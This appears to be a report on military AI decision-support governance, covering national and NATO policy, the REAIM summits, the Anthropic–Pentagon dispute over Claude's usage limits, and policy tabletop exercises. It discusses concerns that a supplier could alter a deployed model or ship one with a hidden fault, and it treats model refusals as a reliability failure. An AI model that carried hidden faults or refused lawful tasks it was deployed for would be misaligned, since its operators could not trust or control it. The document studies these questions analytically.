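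British policy comes closest to requiring an explanation of a system's output. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 principles require relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs, and designers to provide for this from the start. Systems must also be demonstrably reliable. In November 2024 the ministry turned the principles into an internal directive, JSP 936, which calls for ethical risk assessments and makes a senior officer in each part of the ministry responsible for AI. The directive covers software as well as weapons. Staff must follow it, but the family of someone killed in a strike could not sue under it.

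| Text | Force | Does it cover decision support? | Who tests | Who can stop use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Order within the Pentagon | Only as part of a weapon | Developers and military testers | Senior officials before fielding; operators afterwards |
| US ethical principles | Pentagon policy | Yes | The Pentagon and its contractors | The chain of command |
| NATO principles | Political commitment | Yes | NATO or national bodies | Each ally, for its own forces |
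| UK JSP 936 | Order within the ministry | Yes | The ministry and its suppliers | The chain of command |

In every row, an organisation that wants to use the system also decides whether it is good enough. Armies judge most of their equipment this way, but they have a stronger interest in equipment that works when they need it than in a low false-alarm rate, because most of the people harmed by false alarms are on the enemy's side of the front.

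### The ICRC and the Global Commission

The ICRC is more specific about the moment of decision. It asks for a second source and enough time to challenge an output. These are only recommendations, but the ICRC derives them from duties that already bind states, such as the duty to verify a target.

Since 2021 the organisation has called for a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, but it has not proposed a similar ban on opaque decision support. Treating the two differently makes sense if the person who receives the advice is an effective safeguard, but it is hard to defend for a headquarters where the reviewer has 17 seconds to assess that advice.

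The Global Commission on REAIM, an expert group that the Dutch government set up after the first summit, published *Responsible by Design* in September 2025. The commission wants legal and ethical requirements to shape a system from its first specification until its retirement, instead of leaving them to a review at the end. This would help with faults that designers can foresee, such as a display that hides the age of a satellite image, but designers have less control over how many nominations a headquarters later expects each analyst to review.

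### Three summits and a fall in support

About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed the call to action at the first REAIM summit in The Hague. The call committed them to little beyond further discussion. A similar number supported the Seoul summit's *Blueprint for Action*, but China did not. The Blueprint's provisions on explanation are the clearest in the series. Under them, relevant personnel should be able to understand, explain, trace and trust the outputs of military AI. Including "trust" is odd in view of the experiments on explanations, because it gives suppliers a reason to make their displays more persuasive.

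Only 35 of about 80 to 85 delegations at A Coruña in February 2026 endorsed *Pathways to Action*, which followed regional consultations that UNIDIR facilitated. The United States and China did not endorse it. The document is not binding either, but it is more practical, with sections on testing, risk assessment, training and the exchange of information about national oversight. Some governments were reportedly uncomfortable with that detail. Delegates also said that strained relations between the United States and its European allies had made several countries reluctant to sign a joint text. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear that their adversaries will not accept them.

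Fear of disadvantage is a better reason to refuse restrictions on use than to refuse the provisions on testing. An army that bars a useful weapon is at a disadvantage if its enemy keeps the weapon. Testing target-finding software in snow takes time and money, but the army learns whether the software works there, which it would want to know even if no other country tested anything.

### The United Nations

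The best-known talks at the United Nations concern autonomous weapons only. Their week-long conference in November 2026 ended with a pledge to hold further discussions on new rules within two years, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Around 100 countries supported regulating weapons with little or no human oversight, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. The Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of the year. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the result a "significant achievement", since states agreed to work on the elements of a possible accord.

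Even a strong treaty from those talks would probably not cover Maven, because a person approves each target. The General Assembly has a separate process for military AI in general, with informal exchanges in Geneva from 2026. States can discuss decision support there, but the format is not meant for negotiating obligations.

### The limits that Anthropic wanted to keep

While governments were negotiating principles, a major dispute about a model's fitness for war arose over a contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and from 2025 they had their own version, Claude Gov, with looser terms of use than the commercial ones. The terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all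 restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but refused to drop the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake would be. He said that Anthropic based its proposed limits on its knowledge of how these models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the military's operational expertise. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

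Only part of Anthropic's argument is about reliability. A better model might remove the objection to autonomous warfare, and Amodei's public statement referred to what "today's technology" can do safely. Most of the objection to surveillance would remain even if the model were perfect, because it would then be even better at watching people. Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its values. A company may refuse business on such grounds, but the Pentagon could reasonably reply that these are political judgements and that a software supplier has no special expertise in making them.

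Neither limit prohibited decision support. A Claude-based program could search intelligence and flag possible targets, as it reportedly did in the war with Iran, provided that a person decided whether to attack. How many mistaken attacks this requirement prevents depends on how well that person checks the targets. Suppose a model nominates 1,000 targets and 10 are wrong. If nobody reviews them, all 10 lead to mistaken attacks. A reviewer who catches half of the errors leaves 5, and one who has a few seconds for each target and catches a tenth leaves 9. Anthropic's terms would forbid attacks without any review and apparently permit them after the few-second review, although that would lead to almost as many mistaken attacks.

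### The government's objection

Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as denying in February that the department wanted either of the prohibited uses. He said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". The two sides could agree about how to use Claude and still disagree about who should decide. Directive 3000.09 regulates autonomous weapons without banning them, so "all lawful uses" would include them if a later secretary changed his mind, and Anthropic wanted a promise that would hold even if the policy changed.

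The government objected to that promise. Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power" over operations. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but an officer facing incoming missiles could not wait for a supplier to answer a call. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the constitutional argument that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

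On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He told the company that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that the product was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The formal designation followed in early March.

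Michael warned in a four-page supporting memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation, and that the model might "drift" as the company introduced new data. He called the model a "black box" in the hands of a hostile party.

### Two courts, two statutes

Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for public criticism, and that the evidence for the designation was thin. Anthropic had presented uncontradicted evidence that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model running on the Pentagon's systems, which stays the same until the Pentagon installs a new one. Michael had emailed the company on 4 March, two days after the date of his memorandum, that the sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin stressed that the Pentagon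 remained free to choose another supplier.

The government then raised a narrower concern, that Anthropic might supply a new version with a hidden fault. This was its best technical argument, because tests before deployment can miss such a fault, as with the painted symbol on the trucks. But tests can miss hidden faults in any supplier's model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted the government's concession that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

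In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how both rulings can stand. Lin applied a statute about sabotage by an "adversary", while the second statute covers manipulation by "any person" and, in the majority's view, requires no hostile intent. The majority held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company does nothing to the model after delivery. It also disagreed with Lin about motive, attributing this designation to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term rather than to its public statements.

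Judge Gregory Katsas had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but thought them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports her view that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

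Lin's injunction still blocks the broader measures, but the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) wrote that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed pro-government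 rulings in three major cases since 2018.

That same day Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces his complaint that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. He was describing much broader restrictions than the two in the court record, and may have had the stricter commercial terms in mind. If he was right about the military terms, the dispute would directly concern decision support, because many of these systems are meant for managing battles.

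### Who may judge that a model is fit

Neither court decided whether Claude is good enough for any military task. Lin ruled on the government's motives and procedures, and the appeals court ruled on the meaning of a statute. Judges are badly placed to decide whether Claude is good enough, since they would have to rely on tests from one side or the other.

Anthropic knows how it trained Claude and has seen it fail in many settings. But it can't see the Pentagon's prompts or the results, and it does not carry out or supervise the evaluation of models for military use. The Pentagon and its cloud providers evaluate each new model before it enters service, by comparing its behaviour on realistic prompts with that of earlier models and of people. Judging whether a model is fit for use requires combining the supplier's greater knowledge of the model with the armed force's greater knowledge of the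 task.

Suppliers and armed forces both have an interest in whether a tool is judged reliable. A supplier may be tempted to exaggerate a weakness to protect its reputation or, more commonly, to hide one to win a contract. An armed force at war wants the tool to work. In the court's account of the emails, Amodei based his claim about autonomous warfare on training and testing but gave no error rate that the Pentagon could check. The Pentagon answered with an argument about authority and produced no test showing that Claude was reliable enough.

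Governments have a strong claim to decide how armed forces use AI, because voters can remove a government but not a supplier's chief executive, and an army would be hard to command if its software depended on the changing ethical views of several companies. But having the authority to use a model does not mean knowing whether it works. The maker of an aircraft engine states the temperature above which the engine may fail. A general can order the flight anyway and answer for the result, but insisting on a right to every lawful use of the engine does not raise that limit. A contract for AI models could work the same way. It could require the supplier to disclose which tasks its model fails on and how often, and require any official who overrides the warning to sign for that decision.

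This would not fully satisfy either side. Anthropic would lose its veto over autonomous weapons and would have to take its objection to surveillance to Congress, because that objection is not about failure rates. The Pentagon would have to keep evidence that might embarrass it after a mistake. An independent tester could help when the two disagree about failure rates, but it would need access to classified tasks and protection from budget cuts like those that halved the Pentagon's test office.

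By this report's definition of reliability, a model that refuses a required task has failed, whatever the reason, so refusals need to be tested too. Formosa Deportiva reports that the appeals majority accepted the concern that Claude's built-in restrictions could make it unreliable for operations. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access. Because a deployed model does not change, testers can estimate how often it refuses with the same methods they use for other failures, but they can't foresee every refusal or mistake in an unfamiliar crisis.

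### Vague principles and different uses

Critics complain that words such as "appropriate" and "reliable" commit nobody to anything. An army could satisfy most of these texts whether its system is wrong once in a thousand times or once in five. The usual reply is that uses differ too much for one threshold, and it is correct that no single number would suit them all. An error rate that is tolerable in a search tool would be unacceptable in a list of people to attack. Requiring 99 per cent accuracy from both would ban a useful search tool and might still allow a dangerous targeting system.

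Few of the texts require anyone to set a numerical reliability threshold for each use. Differences between uses do not explain this, because governments could let the force choose each threshold and still require it to record the number before deployment, along with the test conditions, the model version and the name of the officer who can withdraw the system. The British directive partly does this by assigning responsibility to particular people. The American principles require well-defined uses, which is part of what setting a threshold requires.

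An enemy who learned a written threshold would know roughly how much deception the system tolerates, so most thresholds would have to stay secret. An officer might also choose a lenient one. But even a secret, lenient threshold would give an inspector or a parliamentary committee something to compare with the record. For Minab, investigators could ask how old an image the command had agreed to accept, and whether anyone had approved using images that were seven years old.

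## How policy forums design scenario exercises

Policy forums use tabletop exercises, facilitated discussions in which participants make decisions inside a fictional scenario. The exercises make people face decisions that they can avoid when endorsing a principle. For example, a delegation can agree that personnel should understand a system's outputs without deciding what personnel should do when they don't. Since 2023, governments, research institutes and armed forces have run several tabletop exercises on military AI, which differ widely in who takes part and in how they determine what happens next in the scenario.

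### The parts of an exercise

An invented example can show the usual parts of an exercise on decision support. A coalition's AI-DSS has nominated a warehouse as a target, identifying it as an ammunition store. A clinic stands next door, and a friendly convoy will pass within range of the enemy's guns in 40 minutes. Participants play a commander, a legal adviser, an engineer from the supplier and a delegate from an aid organisation. Organisers may assign people roles outside their own jobs, so a diplomat may have to decide whether to approve the strike and a software executive may have to advise on the law.

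The organisers then release new information in stages through messages called injects. After ten minutes, the engineer learns that the supplier updated the model last night. After twenty minutes, the aid delegate hears that patients have moved into the warehouse. Neither message goes to the commander, who is short of time, so the engineer has to decide whether the update is worth mentioning to them.

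If the commander sends a drone for a second look, the facilitator must rule on whether it arrives in time and what it sees. The facilitator can look up the answer in a table, roll dice or use their own judgment. In free Kriegsspiel, a nineteenth-century form of wargame, an experienced umpire made these rulings. According to War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, free Kriegsspiel has inspired a new game at the college for which language models write the scenarios.

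Forums hope to learn the most from the debrief, when participants leave their roles and explain what they did. A panel speaker can say that humans must stay in control and also that speed saves lives, and nobody will ask which matters more. The commander in the exercise has 40 minutes and has to choose between them. In the debrief, she might say that she attacked because she assumed the supplier had retested the model after the update, and the engineer might answer that he thought the army did the retesting. Neither would have had a reason to mention these assumptions on a panel.

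### Discussion, game and experiment

People use "exercise" and "wargame" loosely for three formats. In a discussion, participants talk through a scenario without rules that determine the results of their decisions. A rule-based game has such rules, and the results carry over to the next turn. In a controlled experiment, researchers run the same game many times, randomly assign teams to versions that differ in one respect, and compare what the teams do.

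Rautenbach begins his argument for experiments by describing Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The outcome shocked the players and, by his account, helped turn American policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled. A single game can have that effect because it shows that an outcome is possible, but it can't show how likely the outcome is or which of the many events in the game caused it.

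To establish whether a factor such as AI advice causes an outcome, researchers need many more games than a forum can hold. Suppose that 30 per cent of teams escalate a crisis without AI advice and 60 per cent escalate with it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 42 teams of each kind, or 420 people in teams of five. They therefore simplify the game to a few choices that a small team can make quickly. Rautenbach admits that it is difficult to do this without losing the complexity that made the game worth playing. In a simplified game about the warehouse, the engineer and the unmentioned update would probably be among the first details removed.

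### The REAIM war game

The Dutch ministries of foreign affairs and defence commissioned a rule-based game for the first REAIM summit. The rule book, de Nooijer and Stolk's *REAIM War Game*, states that the game is meant to teach players the abilities and limits of military AI and to make them think about the possible consequences of its use. The game takes 24 to about 50 players and lasts at least four hours, according to *REAIM*, Stolk and de Nooijer's (2023) one-page summary for a wargaming conference.

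Students played the scenario exercise at the summit, which had 2,000 attendees and 80 government representatives, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023*. The summit programme, published by the Dutch research centre HCSS, listed an invitation-only student track separately from the ministerial segment.

The students divide into eight factions. Korbash and Idaska are rival great powers. Schiller and ALGOR are companies that want profit and new markets, and an international NGO wants to broker an agreement on military AI. A drug cartel wants to control the city of Sago, Arctic insurgents want their own state, and a hacker collective wants to free the internet from governments. They compete on three boards, one each for the city, the Arctic and cyberspace. Each faction has hidden aims, though the rule book outlines all of them and only advises players to concentrate on their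 own part.

The game has three turns. Each represents 6 to 12 months and is followed by a jump of several years so that the technology can improve. Factions place units on the board, such as drones or patrol boats, and write each unit's AI capabilities on the back of its card. The 26 capabilities come in three levels. Several are decision support, such as software that finds patterns in intelligence to locate an enemy's concentration of force. Each capability's own card describes what it can do, but almost never how often it fails. One exception is the card for a second-level language model, which describes the model as weak in common sense and explanations.

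Players settle most orders by arguing aloud. Suppose Korbash orders its drones to find the cartel's speedboats in Sago's harbour and reveals its card for target-recognition software. The cartel answers that its boats look like everyone else's, and reveals a card for a spoofing capability it obtained from the hackers. Other factions may join in on either side. The facilitator then sets the chance of success, in steps of 10 per cent, and Korbash rolls a ten-sided die numbered 0 to 9, with 0 counting as ten. If the facilitator says 60 per cent, a roll of 1 to 6 succeeds. The further the roll is from the target number, the better or worse the side effects.

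This procedure makes students explain why a system would work in a particular place, which few official texts require. A student who points out that Korbash developed its software in the Arctic can lower the software's chances of success in a city of 20 million people. But those chances also depend on who argues well and what the facilitator knows. Four experts, on subjects such as law and AI, can give advice and make the final decision in disputes. The facilitator has instructions to cut long arguments short, including arguments about realism.

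Every capability can do its task without supervision, and players also decide how much autonomy to allow. Under the rules, allowing less autonomy may make a unit slower or less effective. The rules specify no benefit for doing so, so a faction that keeps a person in the decision has to persuade the facilitator that this will prevent mistakes.

### A severe failure in one order out of twenty

The game has a special rule for severe failures, which it calls critical misses. If the die shows 0, the player rolls again, and a second roll of 6, 7, 8, 9 or 0 produces a critical miss. The facilitator then invents a consequence, which may be a fatal error by the AI or some other accident. The chance for each order is:

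1/10 × 5/10 = 5/100 = 5 per cent

The quality of the AI does not affect the number of severe failures. The facilitator can raise the chance of success when the software is better, but this reduces only the number of ordinary failures.

| Chance of success set by the facilitator | Ordinary failure | Severe failure | Severe failures as a share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 5% | 7% |
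| 60% | 35% | 5% | 13% |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 50% |

De Nooijer and Stolk intend bad side effects to become less likely as the chance of success rises. The special rule works against this because half the failures of an excellent plan are disasters. The rule also covers orders that involve no AI, and it applies equally to factions whether they check every AI output or none.

If every faction uses all its orders, each turn has 24 orders on the two maps and 10 in cyberspace, for a total of 102 in a game. Players will see about five critical misses on average, and the chance that they see none is about half of one per cent. The rule is therefore useful for teaching, because nearly every group of students will watch an operation go badly wrong. It doesn't show how often that happens with real systems, because the designers chose the 5 per cent rate, and counting critical misses over a thousand games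 would only reproduce it.

The rules for development are simpler still. A faction pays for a research project, Game Control rolls for success at odds of between 40 and 80 per cent, and the new capability either exists or doesn't. Research has no critical misses, so a faction never fields a system with a hidden fault like the painted symbol on the trucks. Players also can't spend money on testing, but a small rule change would let them. If a faction had paid for trials, a critical miss would count only if a second roll came up 9 or 0, which would cut the rate to 2 per cent. Both rates would be invented, but students would have to decide whether safety was worth the price of another capability.

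### Four imagined worlds for nuclear command

On 10 April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think-tank, held a one-day workshop in Washington on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Its three subjects were decision support, strategic warning and the updating of target lists. IST's handout for participants, *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability*, puts attendance at more than 60.

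The exercise was a discussion, with no moves, dice or rulings. IST had written four near-future scenarios that differed in how far states had built AI into nuclear command and what they had agreed about it. In the "AI Stability Zone", for instance, AI is deeply embedded, but nearly all nuclear-armed states have accepted common rules and no software may recommend nuclear targets. In "Asymmetric Instability", the United States and China adopt AI cautiously while Russia, Pakistan and North Korea rush to adopt it. Groups answered set questions about each scenario, such as what would have to happen by 2030 for it to arise and how AI would affect human oversight and control of escalation.

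Like the ten-sided die, each of these worlds has an assumption about AI reliability built in, and the two worlds' assumptions are opposites. In the AI Stability Zone, machine learning detects threats more accurately and reduces false alarms. In Asymmetric Instability, hastily built systems have set off false alarms and nearly caused escalation. Participants could work out the consequences of either assumption, but they could not determine through discussion which one was true.

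The Institute for Security and Technology's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025) lists senior guests: serving Air Force and Pentagon officials responsible for nuclear command, a former head of US Strategic Command, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Palantir and Scale AI. It lists no official from another nuclear-armed state, although decisions by Russia, China, Pakistan and North Korea largely determine which of the four worlds comes about. Foreign officials could hardly have joined a discussion of classified American systems, but IST avoided secrets by using fictional scenarios, so it could at least present the same four worlds to a foreign group and compare the answers.

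Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, drew two main lessons from the institute's work in this area: procurement can't keep up with innovation, and the people who operate nuclear command systems are reluctant to add powerful new tools because they distrust the tools and doubt the quality of the data. He still expects AI to gradually enter many parts of nuclear command, including the development of courses of action. The operators' reluctance could be algorithm aversion or sound judgement, and only tests of the tools could show which. IST did not publish how many participants held any of these views.

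A second IST exercise, in the Rocky Mountains that July, gave participants AI tools to use. Reiner admits in a letter in the Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it "was not going well". As his staff added complications and gave the tools a larger role in the decisions, leaders from AI companies kept looking to the former government officials to use the tools and act decisively. The officials countered that industry had the expertise, and that the tools were unfamiliar and untrustworthy.

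This result is more useful than most agreed conclusions because it shows a gap that neither group had expected to matter. Each group had treated competent use of the software as the other's job, as the commander and the engineer did with the retesting in the invented exercise. Nobody in the room acted as the kind of integrator Müller and colleagues describe. The only public account is a letter to the institute's supporters, which does not describe the tools, so readers can't tell whether the officials were right to distrust them.

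### The US Army and the companies it buys from

The US Army's exercises had a more practical aim. In September 2025 Army Secretary Dan Driscoll hosted about 15 chief executives of companies together worth more than $15 trillion. According to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), the event launched Project ARIA, a programme to supply AI models to units in the field, automate budgeting and manage supply chains.

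The second exercise took half a day at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026. Fourteen senior cybersecurity executives from companies including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike met officers from US Cyber Command and Army Cyber Command. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think-tank, helped to design and moderate the exercise. In the scenario, set in 2027, an enemy in the Pacific uses AI to attack Army networks repeatedly, adapting faster than human defenders can respond.

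Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes the event as a free-form seminar. Each executive suggested how to handle the attack, and officers and officials asked questions. The exercise gave no definitive answers, but the Army planned to buy some of the AI tools suggested in it and have two cyber-defence units test them, with the first trials starting within 30 to 90 days. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, noted 19 points for improvement, none of which was a product. His staff also began work on a "risk continuum", a policy on when AI agents may act without a person's approval.

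That policy would move some software out of decision support. AI already helps the Pentagon detect intrusions, which people then deal with. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, wants agents that also respond, and he asked whether the degree of human involvement should depend on the situation, with more risk accepted in war than in peace. The scenario had already partly answered his question, because people can't respond to attacks that come faster than they can act. A scenario in which the Army's own agent shut down a hospital's network by mistake would have pushed the discussion toward more human involvement.

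| Exercise | Who took part | Who is not mentioned as taking part | What settled an outcome | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM war game, 2023 | Students, with experts as arbiters | Ministers, officers and executives as players | Argument, a facilitator's odds and a die | A lesson for the players |
| IST workshop, April 2025 | American officials and officers, AI companies, researchers | Officials of other nuclear-armed states | Nothing; groups answered questions | Scenarios others can study, and a list of obstacles |
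| IST exercise, July 2025 | AI companies, former officials, civil society | Serving officials | Complications added by IST's staff | A dispute over who should use the tools |
| Army exercise, April 2026 | Technology executives, officers, Army officials | Civil society, foreign governments | Nothing; executives advised and officers asked | Tools to test and a policy to write |

### A panel on the same subject

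Governments, companies and civil society often meet to discuss military AI, but few of these sessions give participants a decision-support problem to work on. IST's April workshop set one on nuclear command, and UNIDIR's 2025 tabletop exercises set one using a scenario and votes. The 2025 Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting, also brought these groups together but used a different format. UNIDIR organised the forum's workshop 123 as part of a series of round tables it had founded with Microsoft.

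Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* (2025) describes an hour-long session of short talks, online polling and questions. The speakers came from Microsoft, the ICRC and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. When the moderator asked what AI meant for international peace and security, the reported answers included surveillance, fake news and autonomous weapons, but not decision support.

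Commander Bagus Jatmiko, an Indonesian naval officer, warned that AI systems tend to give users the answers they want to hear. He thought this was dangerous for a commander under pressure, who may accept advice that confirms what he already believes. Alexi Drew of the ICRC wanted forces to teach users how AI systems fail. The speakers also agreed that governments, companies, civil society and individuals share responsibility for governing AI.

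A panel can reach that agreement in an hour because nobody has to give anything up. An exercise could have used Jatmiko's warning as its scenario. One participant would play a captain who suspects that a merchant ship is carrying weapons, and a chatbot would agree with him. The supplier's representative would learn that the same model had given another ship the opposite answer an hour earlier. Participants would then have to say specifically who should stop the boarding party and on what evidence. But the panel was cheap and open to people online, and it let an Egyptian judge and an Indonesian officer raise questions that a scenario written in advance might have left out.

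### Objections to the results

Critics say that whoever writes the scenario decides the result. The Army's exercise is the clearest example, and IST openly asked its participants not to "fight the scenario". IST gave this instruction because time and secrecy limited what the descriptions could contain, and experts who spent the morning disputing the premise would have no time for anything else. IST also left some room for dissent in its question sheet by asking participants what was missing from each world, what excited them as well as what worried them, and how a military could gain an advantage while reducing risk. Scenario authors also don't control everything, since the confusion in the July exercise was not the kind the staff had intended.

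These replies cover the details of a scenario better than its premise. When the question is how far to rely on a system, its reliability is the premise that most needs disputing, and participants who accept it for the day can't then report a finding about it. Organisers can test how much the premise matters by varying it. Suppose a forum tells five tables that the warehouse system was right in 98 per cent of trials and another five that it was right in 80 per cent. A split in which all five tables in the second group refuse the strike and none in the first does would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. With four refusals against one, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five. Ten tables can therefore reveal only a very large effect, but a forum that gives all ten the same briefing can't detect any effect of the premise.

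Organisers recruit people they know who are free that day and can travel, so the participants don't represent any wider population either. Students playing the ministers of Korbash may take risks that no minister would. Rautenbach cites scholars who found that people behave more like their real counterparts in wargames than in surveys or interviews. This favours games over questionnaires, but the advantage is greatest when the players resemble the people who will make the decisions. Group discussion also makes participants' views less independent. When sixty people spend a day in six groups, the members of each group influence one another, so their views are closer to six independent observations than to sixty.

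Organisers can reply that they never wanted a representative sample. A former defence official told Reiner that typical military wargames could not have produced the insights of the July exercise, because companies do not routinely take part. One engineer and one officer may be enough to discover an assumption that two groups hold about each other. The reply fails only when somebody treats the exercise as a survey and reports that most experts favour a certain rule. The exercise still lacks the views of those who did not attend. Software could simulate some of them, since *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025) describes games in which people play alongside or against characters simulated by language models. But a simulated Chinese general would express what a model predicts such a general would say, and the models in *Human vs. Machine* failed to reflect differences in their players'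 backgrounds.

The last objection is that players don't bear the consequences of their choices. The commander in the warehouse exercise is unaffected whether or not there were patients inside. Rautenbach answers that choices have consequences within the game's story, and that players experience it in something like the way they experience real events. The shock of Proud Prophet supports his view. War Room quotes a Scientific American correspondent who watched officers in this tradition at the US Army War College in 1914 and wrote that they were there "to profit by the very mistakes made", which they could do only because the mistakes killed nobody.

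This is a good argument for using exercises as training, but a weaker one for treating them as evidence of what people would do in war. The cadets' aircraft test had the same weakness. Participants also have real interests that the scenario does not mention. An official may choose cautiously because colleagues are watching, and a company may avoid admitting that its product fails in fog. The executives at the Pentagon were advising a customer that had money set aside to buy what they recommended, so they had an incentive to believe that the Army needed more software.

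## UNIDIR's tabletop exercises of 2025

In 2025 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) ran the same tabletop exercise at five regional consultations before the A Coruña summit: in Seoul for Asia-Pacific, Geneva for Europe and North America, Islamabad for West Asia and the Middle East, Nairobi for Africa, and New York for Latin America and the Caribbean. Afina published the participants' votes as percentages in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, so outsiders can check the conclusions against the figures, which they can't do for the exercises that IST and the US Army held.

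### Three purchases in two months

The participants played officials of a state in an escalating conflict and had two months to buy three AI capabilities. The first would disrupt the enemy's radio, infrared and radar signals. The second was a swarm of stealthy drones that navigate by themselves and track the enemy's illicit trade (boats in Seoul, aircraft elsewhere). The third was an AI-DSS, an upgrade to the state's battle-management software that would help commanders make decisions, including whether to use force. UNIDIR set the short deadline because states increasingly want to buy and field AI quickly.

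Each group mixed government delegates with people from companies, universities, civil society and international organisations, and every participant played the role of a buyer. The groups first went through ten assurance measures that UNIDIR had already defined. Each participant then chose three measures for each capability, and the groups discussed the results.

| Measure | What the buyer would get |
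|---|---|
| 1. Iterative legal reviews | Regular reviews of whether the capability complies with international law |
| 2. Iterative performance reviews | Regular reviews of its precision, usefulness and consistency |
| 3. Independent third-party review | Regular audits by an outside body of performance, resilience and robustness |
| 4. Control of maintenance | Complete handover of maintenance from the supplier, including retraining |
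| 5. Control of decommissioning | Complete handover of disposal and the deletion of data |
| 6. Access to pre-deployment information | The training data, test methods and laboratory history |
| 7. Digital forensics | Technical means of investigation, with duties divided among state, supplier and third party |
| 8. Consistent reliability | A supplier who is responsible for keeping the system reliable throughout its life |
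| 9. Disclosure of vulnerabilities | Notice of any new weakness that the supplier discovers after the sale |
| 10. Supplier backdoor | A supplier who can monitor systems in use and look for new weaknesses |

Most of these measures take effect after the sale. The main exception is access to pre-deployment information, which would help the buyer decide whether to accept the system. The list had no option for the buyer to test the system before signing or to postpone the purchase. However, at round tables that UNIDIR held after four of the consultations, participants asked for testing that the state runs or at least approves.

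Two months would leave little time for such tests. Supporting a claim of less than 1 failure in 1,000 with 3,000 failure-free trials would require 50 trials a day for 60 days. A state without its own test range would depend on the supplier's results, which makes the sixth measure more important than its place in a list of ten suggests.

### How the regions voted on decision support

Because attendance varied, UNIDIR published each region's votes as shares of that region's total. These are the shares for the AI-DSS, in per cent.

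| Measure | Africa | Asia-Pacific | West Asia and the Middle East | Europe and North America | Latin America and the Caribbean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal reviews | 17.1 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 16.1 | 18.5 |
| 2. Performance reviews | 10.9 | 12.6 | 8.8 | 16.1 | 14.8 |
| 3. Third-party review | 2.3 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 16.1 | 11.1 |
| 4. Control of maintenance | 14.7 | 4.2 | 14.7 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 5. Control of decommissioning | 2.3 | 0 | 4.4 | 0 | 3.7 |
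| 6. Pre-deployment information | 17.1 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 3.2 | 14.8 |
| 7. Digital forensics | 7.0 | 10.5 | 14.7 | 19.4 | 14.8 |
| 8. Consistent reliability | 20.9 | 18.9 | 7.4 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
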